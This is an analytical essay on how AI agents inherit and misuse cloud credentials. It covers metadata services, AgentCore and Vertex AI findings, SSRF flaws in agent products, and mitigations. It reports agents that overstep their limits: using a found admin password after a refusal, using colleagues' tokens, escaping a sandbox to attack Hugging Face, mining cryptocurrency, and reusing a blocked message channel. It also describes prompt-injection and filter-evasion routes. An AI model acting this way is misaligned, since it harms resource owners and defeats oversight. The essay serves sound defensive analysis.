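Running an agent's code in a sandbox does not always remove its authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes a development agent that works in a sandboxed container but can start automated build and deployment jobs. Those jobs run with production credentials, and the agent can write the scripts they execute.

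Agents limited to fixed tools can cause similar trouble. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three software kits for connecting models to tools. All three let a developer choose which tools to offer the model. By default, none checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model supplies, such as the account that receives a payment. An agent built this way might never see the payment credential, but it could still direct the tool that holds it. The second premise is then false, but the tool can still become a confused deputy.

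### More authority than the task needs

An owner could give the agent its own role that permits only what its task requires, like Kruse's policy for reading a single file. This makes the third premise false for an agent that does one fixed job.

It works less well for a general-purpose agent. Write Priv(*w*) for the privileges of the role *w* and Need(*t*) for the privileges that task *t* requires. If the agent is to do tasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ under one role, the role must satisfy

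Priv(*w*) ⊇ Need(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ Need(*t*ₙ).

While the agent works on *t*₁, it therefore also has the privileges that only the other tasks need. Even the narrowest role that works is too broad for individual tasks, unless they all need the same privileges. If the engineer asks the agent to explain some missing summaries on Monday and to delete expired ones on Tuesday, the role has to allow deletion on Monday too, unless someone changes it between the tasks.

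*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) describes the same gap on supercomputers shared by many research projects. In its example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to debug a failed job in project A. Instructions planted in a log lead the agent to read project B's files. The user's account permits this, so the agent exceeds the authority implied by the debugging task but not the account's standing authority. The controls on such machines do not usually record the limits of a task's authority.

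People may not know in advance what access a task requires either. An agent investigating why summaries are missing might need only the local error messages, or it might need to read the bucket's settings, and the engineer can't be sure which until the cause is known. An administrator who wants the agent to succeed has a reason to grant access to both.

### One signature for every program

The storage service checks that a request carries the role's signature, which is the same whether the log program or the agent made the request. *Agent Authenticator* lists this inability to tell which program made a request as one of its four classes of failure. According to *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, the shared supercomputers may record a hijacked agent's actions only as permitted activity by the user.

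Cloud providers can use information beyond the signature to identify agents. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Anomalous Access to Metadata Service* describes a detector for attempts by AI agents to fetch a service account's token from the metadata server. Google can therefore sometimes distinguish an agent from other software when the agent obtains the credential. But the detector produces a finding for someone to investigate, and rates it low severity by default.

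The guidance for a similar detection rule, Elastic's *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request*, explains that these alerts are hard to interpret because legitimate start-up, login and maintenance scripts also request role credentials, so an investigator has to check the exact command and the program that started it. Those details are available on the machine but are not sent to the storage service with the request. The fourth premise therefore holds for the service when it decides whether to allow a request, but less so for an investigator who examines the machine afterwards.

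The premise is false if the agent has its own role, because the agent's requests then reach the storage service under a different identity, and the owner can write rules for that identity.

### What "unintended" means

A role's policy is not enough to determine whether a use of authority was intended. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it and what objective it serves. They judge an action against six things: the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, its memory, the state of its environment, the parties who have proved their identity, and a map of who may access what, of which a role's policy contains only a part.

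For inherited credentials, the question comes down to three facts about each privilege:

- **Granted:** the role's policy allows it.
- **Needed:** the agent cannot do the task without it.
- **Known:** the operator, meaning the person who set the agent to work, realised that the agent's code could use it.

If *K* is the set of privileges the operator knew about, the unintended authority for task *t* is

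*U*(*t*) = Priv(*w*) ∖ (Need(*t*) ∪ *K*),

that is, everything the role grants that the task does not need and the operator did not know about. If the operator knew that the role could read the payroll bucket and started the agent anyway, that access was an accepted excess. It may have been a poor decision, and an attacker who exploits it is still acting without permission, but somebody did decide.

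The administrator who knows what the server's role permits may not know that an agent now runs there, and the engineer who starts the agent has often never read the role's policy.

The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

| Case | Granted | Needed | Known | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer tells the agent to upload a file with the cloud account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intended |
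| The agent uploads the file, and a software library silently uses the role | Yes | Yes | No | Unplanned, but within the task |
| The agent reads a token it does not need and never uses it | Yes | No | Usually not | Unintended authority, exposed but unused |
| The role permits nothing | No | No | Either | No authority over the company's resources |

In the first case, the instruction covers only what the upload requires. The engineer's mention of the cloud account does not mean they intended the agent to read the payroll bucket as well.

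In the second case, the default credential chain supplied the credentials. The engineer wanted the upload and would probably have approved of the method, so little has gone wrong. But if the engineer isn't personally allowed to write to that bucket, the agent has become a confused deputy by doing what the engineer asked.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) proposes that an agent serving several people from a shared store of their logins should act only in the account of the person who made the request. This rule works because each stored login has an owner. It can't be applied to a machine's role, because the role doesn't belong to any of the people who might give the agent a task.

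Researchers differ on how to treat the third case. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which studies agents that repair code, counts a request to read a private key or a file of AWS credentials as unsafe in itself. The scoring rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) separate searching for a credential, finding it and using it. There is good reason to count reading a token as an incident, though a lesser one, because the token becomes part of the model's input and may be saved in a log, and a bearer token works for anyone who later reads that log.

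An agent whose role grants no permissions can still learn which role it is running under. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* points out that the AWS call that returns the caller's identity needs no permission, and that an execution role cannot forbid it. The agent has nothing else to misuse until somebody adds a permission to the role.

### Three causes of use

An agent may use inherited authority because doing so is convenient for its task. In one of Goel's test scenarios, the agent only needed to read and write files and had tools for both, but it used the shell instead in 40% of runs. Nobody had attacked the agent, and Goel does not describe anything blocking it.

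Prompt injection is a different cause, because the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. Siu and colleagues' definition of indirect prompt injection requires both that the agent follows an unauthorised source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

Models differ greatly in how often they act on planted instructions. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models in which planted text asked for an unauthorised action and presented it as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. These rates count attempts in a sandbox, and no real system was harmed.

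The attacker's wording also affects how often an agent attempts the action. GLM-4.7 did so in 28% of trials when the planted request was crude and in 100% when it seemed necessary for the task. An attacker who can guess what the engineer will ask the agent to do therefore has a considerable advantage.

The third cause is the model's own search for a way around an obstacle. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) tested this by giving agents a database identity with limited rights and leaving an administrator's name and password in one of the tables. No agent used the password in any of the 288 trials, but none had come across it either. In 127 of those trials, the agent instead retried under another identity it had guessed, such as "admin" or "root".

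The behaviour also appeared in the study's main set of 4,032 trials with restricted identities, where the agent saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them (23%). In 18 of those 24, someone had asked the agent to change the database's structure, which its identity was not allowed to do. After the refusal, the agent looked through the tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. Of the 24 uses, 23 came in tasks outside the control set, and all 23 followed a refusal.

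Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, accounted for all 24 uses, so the rate may not apply to larger ones. The agents also found the password themselves instead of receiving it from their environment, and it lies outside Priv(*w*). They needed the authority it gave to do what the user had asked, but the owner had deliberately withheld that authority, so need alone does not make a use of authority acceptable.

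*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tests for similar behaviour with a colleague's access token. One task is to publish a code change. In one example, an agent whose own login had failed found a colleague's token in a handover note and saved it for use. It then reread the task and decided it shouldn't use someone else's token. In another example, an agent used a token from a file marked "do not share". The audit rates this use as severe.

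Under the scoring rules, it is also no excuse that the deadline was real, that the colleague would obviously have agreed, or that any user of the machine could read the token. It counts as worse if the agent reasoned that the action was borderline and went ahead anyway.

A model that never obeyed planted text would remove only the second of the three causes, so prevention also has to address the other two. An agent that is denied access on a cloud machine also needs to search less than the agents in the database study did, because the metadata address is publicly known and the same on every instance.

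### Goel's experiment

Goel, a researcher at Microsoft, tested inheritance more directly, using an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, sending web requests and starting a pipeline (an automated series of jobs). Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a simple safeguard, for a total of 80 runs. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading secrets or sending them over the network.

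| Scenario | Safeguard | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has a shell but needs only file tools | Shorter list of allowed tools | 40%, 0% | 70%, 60% |
| Repository files contain planted instructions | Content filter | 90%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Removal of secrets from the environment | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
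| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |

In the third scenario, which involves inherited secrets, the agent behaved unsafely in every run before Goel cleaned the environment and in none afterwards. Cleaning took about 23 seconds and did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the unsafe rate. With a 95% Wilson interval, ten unsafe runs out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as 72%, and none out of ten with a rate as high as 28%. Goel presents the experiment as an illustration with one model and synthetic tasks, not as an estimate of how common the problem is.

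The result also follows largely from the mechanism, because a shell command can read any secret in the environment variables it inherits but can't read secrets that have been removed from them. The result confirms the first two premises for environment variables. It is weaker evidence of what agents choose to do with a secret, because reading one was enough for a run to count as unsafe.

Goel did not test a metadata service, so the figures may not apply to one. A command that lists environment variables will display any secrets among them, perhaps by accident. Metadata credentials appear only if a program requests them, so accidental exposure is probably rarer. The safeguard of removing variables from the environment would not protect metadata credentials, because the metadata address would remain reachable.

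### The ROME incident

An Alibaba research team trained ROME, a model that writes and runs code. The team's report, *Let It Flow* (2025), does not support Goel's description of an incident involving the model. Goel says the incident shows how an agent deployed in a company can act as an insider threat "through inherited credentials and over-broad authority".

According to the report, the events happened during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. It then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent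 was running code.

In the most striking episode, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer reach back in. It also used graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks. There is no mention of inherited credentials in the account of the incident, and the agent was not working for a company's staff.

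Goel's source was an opinion column, SC Media's *The ROME Incident*. The column dates the events to 3–7 March 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a training report from December 2025. It also describes the agent using linked billing accounts and corporate digital wallets to authorise payments, but the training team's account of the incident includes no such payments.

ROME is relevant to the argument about inheritance. The agent's code used the servers' processors and network connection because it ran on those servers. Its authority came from where it ran, and nobody meant the agent to use that authority for mining. The incident is not evidence that the agent obtained or used a cloud credential.

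### Agents that used credentials they found

Better evidence about credentials comes from reports that two AI developers published in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into real systems during security tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models and found three incidents across six runs. The tests required the model to break into a fictional company's machines. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

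In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name, extracting application and infrastructure credentials. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The package sent that company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to reach more of the company's infrastructure.

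The scanner fits the first two premises because code running on it could obtain its owner's credentials. Anthropic's account does not mention a metadata service or specify where on the scanner the credentials were. The models were also doing what their task called for, and they had been told it was a simulation.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents in one of its security tests escaped their sandbox in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently looking for material to help them solve the test. They used login credentials that other people had exposed on the internet, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run code on 41 of its production servers. When that code started on a server, it collected temporary credentials for the node's role from the metadata service.

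Each identity's permissions determined what the agents could do next. One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, used a node's credentials to read information about that node and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for wider listings and for Secrets. Another agent used a server's service-account token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. That secret gave it read-only access to everything an administrator could see in a cluster. The agents had administrative access across several clusters within 13 hours of first running code in one pod.

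This case is closer to a break-in than to an owner's agent inheriting its host's role, because Hugging Face did not deploy these agents. It shows that an agent's code can obtain metadata credentials once it runs on a machine, and that the damage depends largely on the third premise. The agents also gained access inside OpenAI, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of these incidents shows a company's own agent using the metadata credentials of its assigned machine during ordinary work.

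An earlier episode at OpenAI fits the inheritance argument more closely, although it involved a shared login rather than a cloud role. OpenAI had given its research agents credentials for Artifactory, an internal package store, so they could install the software they needed. In May, an agent lacked a file it needed for its task and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and they came to use the store as a message board. OpenAI states that the agents did this with the credentials they had been given, without exploiting a vulnerability.

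The agents needed to read from the store to install packages, but the shared credentials also let them write to it. OpenAI had granted write access without expecting this use, and the agents turned to it when they could not get a file the usual way. On 5 and 6 July, after agents had taken over the store and caused an outage, OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new research workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. Two days later, agents were again passing messages through Artifactory, this time in folder names.

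## Credentials inside managed agent sandboxes

Several cloud companies now rent out sandboxes in which agents can run code. Whether code in a sandbox can reach other systems is separate from whether it has authority over them, though a customer may take the word "sandbox" to rule out both. On Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for building and running agents, a sandbox can keep code away from other customers' machines and still give it a role's credentials.

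### A small machine for each session

AWS made AgentCore generally available in late 2025. It runs each session in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own memory and files, and destroys the machine when the session ends. If the company moved its log agent to AgentCore, two engineers using it in separate sessions would get separate microVMs. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, code cannot escape its microVM or reach other customers' workloads.

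Each microVM also has a metadata service, at the same numeric address as on EC2, which supplies the credentials of an execution role. The same AWS page warns that "any code or actor running inside the microVM" can get them. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* describes this arrangement in four parts of the platform:

| Component | What runs in the microVM | Execution role |
|---|---|---|
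| Runtime | The customer's own agent program | Required |
| Harness | A ready-made agent loop, built on Runtime | Required |
| Code Interpreter | Code that an agent or another caller submits | Optional |
| Custom Browser | A web browser that an agent operates | Optional |

Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* reports that AWS provides a standard code interpreter with no credentials. An agent that only needs to do calculations can therefore run its code in an isolated microVM that has no role credentials to expose. The code gains authority when a customer creates a custom interpreter and attaches a role to it, for example to let the code read stored files.

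In September 2026, BeyondTrust published an attack that obtained credentials without breaking the sandbox's isolation. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AWS's Python library for AgentCore had a helper that installed software packages in the Code Interpreter, and that a specially written package name could make the helper run a command as well. BeyondTrust used this to read the execution role's temporary credentials from inside the microVM.

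The attack needed a vulnerable version of the library, a custom interpreter with a role, and a way for an outsider to influence the package name, such as through a web page or code repository that the agent read. AWS fixed the flaw, BeyondTrust found a way past the fix, and AWS blocked that too in version 1.18.1. AWS also told customers not to pass model-generated package names to the helper. This severely restricts an agent that is supposed to install whatever it needs, because the model normally chooses the packages.

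### What network isolation leaves open

The Code Interpreter has a network setting called sandbox mode, which AWS's documentation used to describe as "complete isolation with no external network access". Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* tested this mode and found that code running in it could not reach the public internet or most AWS services, but could list the customer's storage buckets. The code listed them with ordinary requests to the storage service, so the interpreter must have had access to its role's credentials.

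Sonrai found the credentials at the metadata address. A filter rejected submitted code that mentioned the address, but it was easy to evade. The interpreter returned the credentials as the code's output, and Sonrai used them from outside the sandbox to call services that the sandbox could not reach.

Network isolation therefore limits what code can do with the role from inside the sandbox, but not what someone can do with a copy of the credentials. Suppose the company's interpreter has a role that permits reading the summaries bucket and starting new servers. Code in the sandbox could only read the bucket, while a person with the copied credentials could do both.

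Sonrai acted as someone who already had permission to run code in the interpreter. An employee with that permission gains everything the role allows, even if their own account allows much less. Sonrai concludes that a sandboxed interpreter is no safer against such a person than one with internet access. An outsider who plants instructions in a web log is in a weaker position, because the output goes to the agent and they have to find a way to retrieve it.

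In April 2026, Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) reported that sandbox mode still looked up internet domain names. A lookup reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so code in the sandbox can put data into the name it looks up, and the owner can send instructions back in the answer. The published test sent only the text "my-secret", but the same channel could carry credentials.

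Unit 42 adds that customers often attach more powerful roles to sandboxed interpreters because they trust the isolation. This is plausible, but Unit 42's report gives no figures for it.

AWS responded by changing its description of sandbox mode to state that code can use the storage service and look up domain names. AWS recommends that customers who need complete isolation run the interpreter in a private network they control, where they can add a firewall for domain lookups.

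The metadata also contained a presigned URL that AWS's software uses to send logs from the microVM to a bucket AWS owns. The URL appeared to allow uploads to only one place, and AWS confirmed that its scope was narrow. This makes it close to a capability, whereas the customer's code gets a role, and every command can use all of the role's permissions.

### A metadata service without a session check

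Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service, like IMDSv1, did not require a session token. Unit 42 reported this to AWS on 17 November 2025, six years after AWS introduced session tokens on EC2, and called it a "critical security regression".

Unit 42 does not count the missing session-token check as a vulnerability in the Code Interpreter, because the submitted code it is built to run can get a token as easily as it can send a plain request. The Runtime hosts the customer's own agent program, and outsiders are not supposed to be able to run code there. But if that program had an SSRF flaw, an outsider could have used it to obtain the role's credentials. Unit 42 shows that the metadata service would have answered a forged request, though it does not present a flawed agent that sends one.

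The report's conclusion combines the missing session check and the domain lookups into "a complete attack". That attack begins with code already running in the sandbox, so the session check would have made little difference to it. The two findings are more serious when considered separately, because the lookups weaken the isolation of submitted code and the missing check exposed ordinary agent programs to forged requests.

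On 14 February 2026, AWS made the session token mandatory for all newly deployed agents. In accounts that had never used AgentCore's microVMs, the requirement also covers new interpreters and browsers. In other accounts, new interpreters and browsers accept requests with or without the token by default. Agents deployed before the change also accept requests without the token until their owner changes a setting, which Trend Micro's *Require MMDSv2 for AgentCore runtime* tells customers to check. AWS handled the move to IMDSv2 on EC2 in much the same way.

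### Roles that a setup tool creates

Many developers did not write their agent's execution role themselves. AWS offered a starter toolkit that could deploy an agent with one command. The command also created a memory store for the agent's past conversations, a place for its container image, and an execution role. In the second part of its report, Unit 42 examined the permissions of the generated role and found that most of them applied to every resource of a given type in the account. An agent with this role could:

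- download any container image in the account, including other agents' images and those of unrelated programs;
- read and change other agents' memories;
- run code in any code interpreter, under that interpreter's own role;
- start any other agent.

An agent with permission to use any interpreter could gain authority well beyond its own role. For example, if a company deployed an agent to answer questions about log formats, and another team had an interpreter that could read payroll files, the agent could read those files by sending code to that interpreter.

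To read another agent's memories, an attacker needed the memory store's identifier, which is hard to guess. Unit 42 used one agent's role to download another's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. It calls the combination "Agent God Mode", which overstates the case somewhat because the permissions cover AgentCore resources and container images, not the whole account. Unit 42 also assumes that the attacker has already taken over one agent. Its evidence that the attacker could then start other agents and use their interpreters is the text of the policy, which is clear enough.

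In October 2026, the security company Zenity announced a chain of AgentCore flaws it called AgentCorruption. Eswar (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* that a single malicious prompt could let an attacker steal credentials and take over other agents in the same account and region.

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's generated roles "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* notes that users are now advised to move from the starter toolkit to a newer command-line tool. Switching tools does not solve the problem by itself, because AWS's current security page carries the same warning about policies that the newer tool creates.

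Even narrow roles do not keep agents' permissions separate when the agents share a machine. AgentCore can also run agents on EC2 instances in the customer's own account, and several agents may then use one instance. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that any code on the instance can read every agent's execution role credentials. It tells customers not to put agents that need different permissions in the same session. If the log agent and a payroll agent shared an instance, each could use the other's role.

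### Google's default service agent

On AgentCore, the customer attaches the role or runs the tool that creates it. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine gave the agents it hosted an identity that the customer had not set up. This identity was a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act in a customer's project.

In *Double Agents*, Unit 42 tested what this account could do by deploying an agent with a tool that fetched the account's credentials from Google's metadata server and returned them. The credentials let the researchers read everything in every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent that the log company deployed to explain error messages could have read the company's payroll bucket, although nobody there had granted it that access.

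The credentials also worked on some of Google's own resources. Unit 42 used them to download private container images containing the service's core software, which ordinary customer accounts could not open. It could also list other restricted images it had not known about, and it read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted the agent. Those files mentioned another restricted bucket, but the credentials did not open it. Google said separate controls prevented the service agent from changing its production images, so an attacker could not have used this access to plant code in other customers' agents.

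The token's scopes, which customers could not edit, also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The scopes alone gave no access to anyone's email, because the account lacked the necessary permissions by default. The old Compute Engine defaults instead combined narrow scopes with a powerful role.

Unit 42's test shows that anyone who could deploy an agent, or run code inside one, could have obtained the credentials. For example, a developer with permission to deploy agents but not to read a payroll bucket could have used an agent to read it. Because Unit 42 wrote the agent that exposed the credentials, the test does not show that an outsider could get them from an agent built for legitimate use.

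Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and what they can do. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. Unit 42 does not report that Google removed the default service agent's access to storage.

Google responded differently to a fault in Dialogflow CX, its platform for building chatbots. The platform lets developers add short pieces of Python code, and researchers at the security company Varonis found that the code of all the agents in a project ran in one shared environment with excessive privileges. Someone who could edit one agent could overwrite files there and take control of the others, according to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026). Here the isolation between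 agents also failed, and Google patched the product between April and June 2026.

### Agent products that fetch web addresses

An outsider may not need to run code to steal credentials if the agent product fetches URLs on request. Many assistants do this, so they may be vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF). The credentials at risk often belong to the company that runs the product.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building chat assistants, lets a customer define a web request that the assistant sends when a user types a certain phrase. Tenable bypassed the tool's block on requests to the metadata address and obtained an access token for the machine's managed identity (*Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF*, 2024). Azure requires a fixed header on metadata requests, but this did not stop the attack because customers could set the headers themselves.

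Tenable used the token to obtain the keys to an internal Microsoft database. A firewall blocked outside computers from the database, but Copilot Studio was inside the firewall, and Tenable gained read and write access through it. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* reports that customers shared this infrastructure, although the researchers did not immediately see any other customer's data.

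Tenable reported the flaw on 21 June 2024 and noticed the first fixes on 18 July. Microsoft rated it critical and announced on 6 August that it had fully mitigated it, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. Customers did not have to do anything.

A similar flaw in ChatGPT became public in November 2025. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, found the flaw while building a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT customized by a user. The "Actions" feature, which contacts outside services at addresses the user supplies, did not check those addresses properly. Krut used the feature to query Azure's metadata service and obtained an access token for the identity that ChatGPT's server ran under. The token could have given access to OpenAI's cloud resources. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and patched it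 quickly.

Smaller products have had the same problem. TheLibrarian.io, an AI assistant, relied on its model to refuse requests to fetch pages from private addresses. The model refused plain requests, but Mindgard's *TheLibrarian.io Internal Cloud Environment Access via web_fetch Tool* (2025) found that disguised ones could get it to fetch internal information. This supports David C's advice not to rely on the model for such limits.

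Flaws in shared components can affect many agents at once. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25580* describes a flaw in Pydantic AI, a software kit for building agents. Applications built with it could fetch a file from the metadata address if they accepted message histories from outside users. The first fix missed some ways of writing the address. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-46678*, the remaining flaw affected only applications that had deliberately allowed downloads from local addresses, and version 1.99.0 fixed it.

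In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in a server that provides tools to agents. According to CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-81093*, one tool checked an address's format but not its destination, so any caller could use it to read the host machine's credentials.

### A flaw or expected behaviour

Microsoft and OpenAI accepted that their products had vulnerabilities, but AWS did not accept that the credentials in its interpreters were one. It told Sonrai that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers are responsible for giving roles suitable permissions. This follows AWS's shared responsibility model. For AgentCore, AWS is responsible for isolating the microVMs and for the underlying infrastructure, while customers are responsible for the roles, the commands that run in a session and preventing prompt injection.

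The different responses have a technical basis. In Copilot Studio and ChatGPT, a feature for contacting outside services reached an internal address it was not supposed to reach. AgentCore's metadata service gives a role's credentials to code that the customer chose to run under that role. But the flaws in Copilot Studio and ChatGPT also put Microsoft's and OpenAI's own credentials at risk, whereas the role exposed on AgentCore belongs to the customer.

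AWS has a good case for its basic design. Code that reads a bucket needs permission, AWS cannot know which buckets a customer's agent should read, and programs on EC2 have obtained credentials this way since 2012. A customer who does not want the code to have a role can configure the interpreter without one.

Two facts weaken the case. AWS had described sandbox mode as complete isolation, so customers who believed this had less reason to worry about the role's permissions. AWS had also put a filter in front of the metadata address, which suggests it did not want callers to fetch the credentials directly, though it later called such access expected.

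The duties that AWS assigns to customers are also hard to carry out in full. If David C is right about prompt injection, no customer can promise to prevent it. AWS's rule for roles has its own difficulty. It advises that an execution role should have no more privileges than anyone who can invoke the agent. If callers *p*₁ to *p*ₘ can invoke an agent with role *w*, the rule requires

Priv(*w*) ⊆ Priv(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*p*ₘ).

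But the role must also cover everything that the agent's tasks *t*₁ to *t*ₙ need. Both conditions can hold only if

Need(*t*₁) ∪ … ∪ Need(*t*ₙ) ⊆ Priv(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ Priv(*p*ₘ),

which means that every caller must already be allowed to do everything that any of the tasks requires. This works for an engineer's personal assistant. It fails for an agent that lets support staff ask about a customer's summaries without giving them access to the bucket, which is a common reason to build an agent. And if a website invokes the agent on behalf of its visitors, the caller that AWS sees is the website's own role. The company can then follow the rule exactly while strangers direct an agent whose privileges they lack.

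The researchers' case is strongest where customers did not make the choice. AWS designed the metadata service without a session check, and customers could not patch it. AWS also defined the starter toolkit's broad roles. It fixed the metadata service for new agents but dealt with the roles mainly by adding a warning, which helps only developers who read it. Customers are even harder to hold responsible on Vertex AI, where Google created the account and chose its permissions.

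The security companies and the cloud providers both have a commercial interest. Unit 42's reports recommend products from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, for finding agents with too many privileges. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged access, and Zenity sells a security product for AgentCore. Sonrai, Tenable and the other security companies also benefit from customers' concern, which may explain names like "God Mode" and "Double Agents". AWS and Google benefit if customers see a problem as one of configuration. Readers need not trust either side on the main facts, because AWS's own documentation confirms that code can read the credentials and that the generated roles are too broad.

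### Whether attackers have used these weaknesses

The AgentCore and Vertex AI reports describe what the researchers did in their own cloud accounts, and none identifies a real attack that used the same weakness. For the Copilot Studio flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2024-38206* (2024) lists exploitation as "none".

Attackers have tried server-side request forgery against at least one chat product. ThaiCERT's *SSRF Vulnerability in Open-Source ChatGPT Developed by Chinese Developer Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports 10,479 attempts in one week from a single IP address. The target was an independent program based on ChatGPT, not OpenAI's product. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded or whether any obtained cloud credentials.

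The lack of known attacks on the managed platforms is weak evidence that none has happened, because the default logs would miss much of the activity. CloudTrail records the creation of a code interpreter, but BeyondTrust found that it records code being run in one only if the customer turns on extra logging. Even then it leaves out the code itself, which the customer has to capture in a separate log. AWS does log commands that callers run directly in the Runtime. For the Custom Browser, no available log shows what happened during a session.

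If someone uses copied credentials elsewhere, CloudTrail attributes the requests to the interpreter's own role, as Sonrai Security notes.

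## Withholding, narrowing or brokering the credentials

A company that runs an agent can withhold a machine's credentials from it, narrow them or broker them. Withholding means giving the agent's environment no workload identity, blocking the metadata address and mounting no Kubernetes token. Narrowing leaves a credential in the environment but limits what it permits, how long it lasts or where it works. Brokering keeps the credential outside the sandbox in a trusted component, the credential broker, which adds the credential to requests it approves.

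Withholding makes the first premise of the inheritance argument false, because the environment no longer gives credentials to every process inside it. Narrowing weakens the third premise, that the credentials permit more than the task needs. If the narrowed role belongs to the agent alone, the storage service can also distinguish the agent's requests from the log program's, which makes the fourth premise false. Brokering keeps the credential from the agent, but the agent can still use some of the credential's authority by sending requests through the broker.

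Suppose the company wants an agent to read the summaries in one bucket, find out why some are malformed, correct the log program's code and open a pull request on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed code change that other engineers review before accepting it. The task needs one privilege from AWS and another from GitHub. AWS publishes a sample coding agent that does the GitHub part of such a task. In each session, the agent copies a code repository, edits files, runs shell commands, uploads the changes and opens the pull request. The shell commands could read a GitHub credential kept in that session.

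### An environment with nothing to inherit

The company could withhold both credentials by having trusted software copy the summaries into the sandbox before the agent starts. When the agent finishes, that software collects the edited files and opens the pull request. The agent's code never contacts AWS or GitHub, so an instruction planted in a summary cannot make it read another bucket or delete a repository. This works if the engineer knows in advance which files the agent needs. If the agent finds that the fault began a month earlier, it has to stop and ask for older summaries.

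The owner also has to close every route to a credential, and Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has at least two. According to AWS's *Learn how EKS Pod Identity grants pods access to Amazon services*, a program on each node gives pods their role credentials at 169.254.170.23. A firewall rule that blocks only the usual metadata address therefore leaves this route open. The second route is the node's metadata service, and AWS warns that a pod that can reach it may be able to get other pods' roles as well as the node's. Setting `automountServiceAccountToken` to `false` closes neither route.

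Blocking the metadata service on existing machines can break software that nobody knew was using it. A program with no configured credentials may have been getting them from the service for years through the default credential chain. Convox, which sells a platform for running applications, advises owners to list every service that calls AWS, confirm how each one gets its credentials and try the block on a test system first. A new sandbox built for an agent avoids most of this work because it runs no older software.

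### A smaller role for each task

With narrowing, the agent reads the bucket directly. The company creates a role that can read only that bucket and assigns the role to the agent alone. On EKS, an administrator can do this by creating a service account for the agent and linking it to the role. The role doesn't grant access to GitHub, so the agent also needs a GitHub token, which the company can limit to one repository.

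A role for a general-purpose agent has to cover the needs of all its tasks, which makes it too broad for most of them. AWS offers a partial answer in the session policy, a second policy that applies to one set of temporary credentials. AWS allows an action only if the role's policy and the session policy both allow it. If Sess(*t*) is the set of privileges that the session policy for task *t* allows, the agent's credentials carry

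Priv(*w*) ∩ Sess(*t*).

In the earlier example, the agent explained missing summaries on Monday and deleted expired ones on Tuesday. Its role has to permit deletion, but Monday's session policy can leave that permission out. AWS recommends session policies for Kubernetes pods partly because a company that creates a separate role for every purpose may reach its account's role limit.

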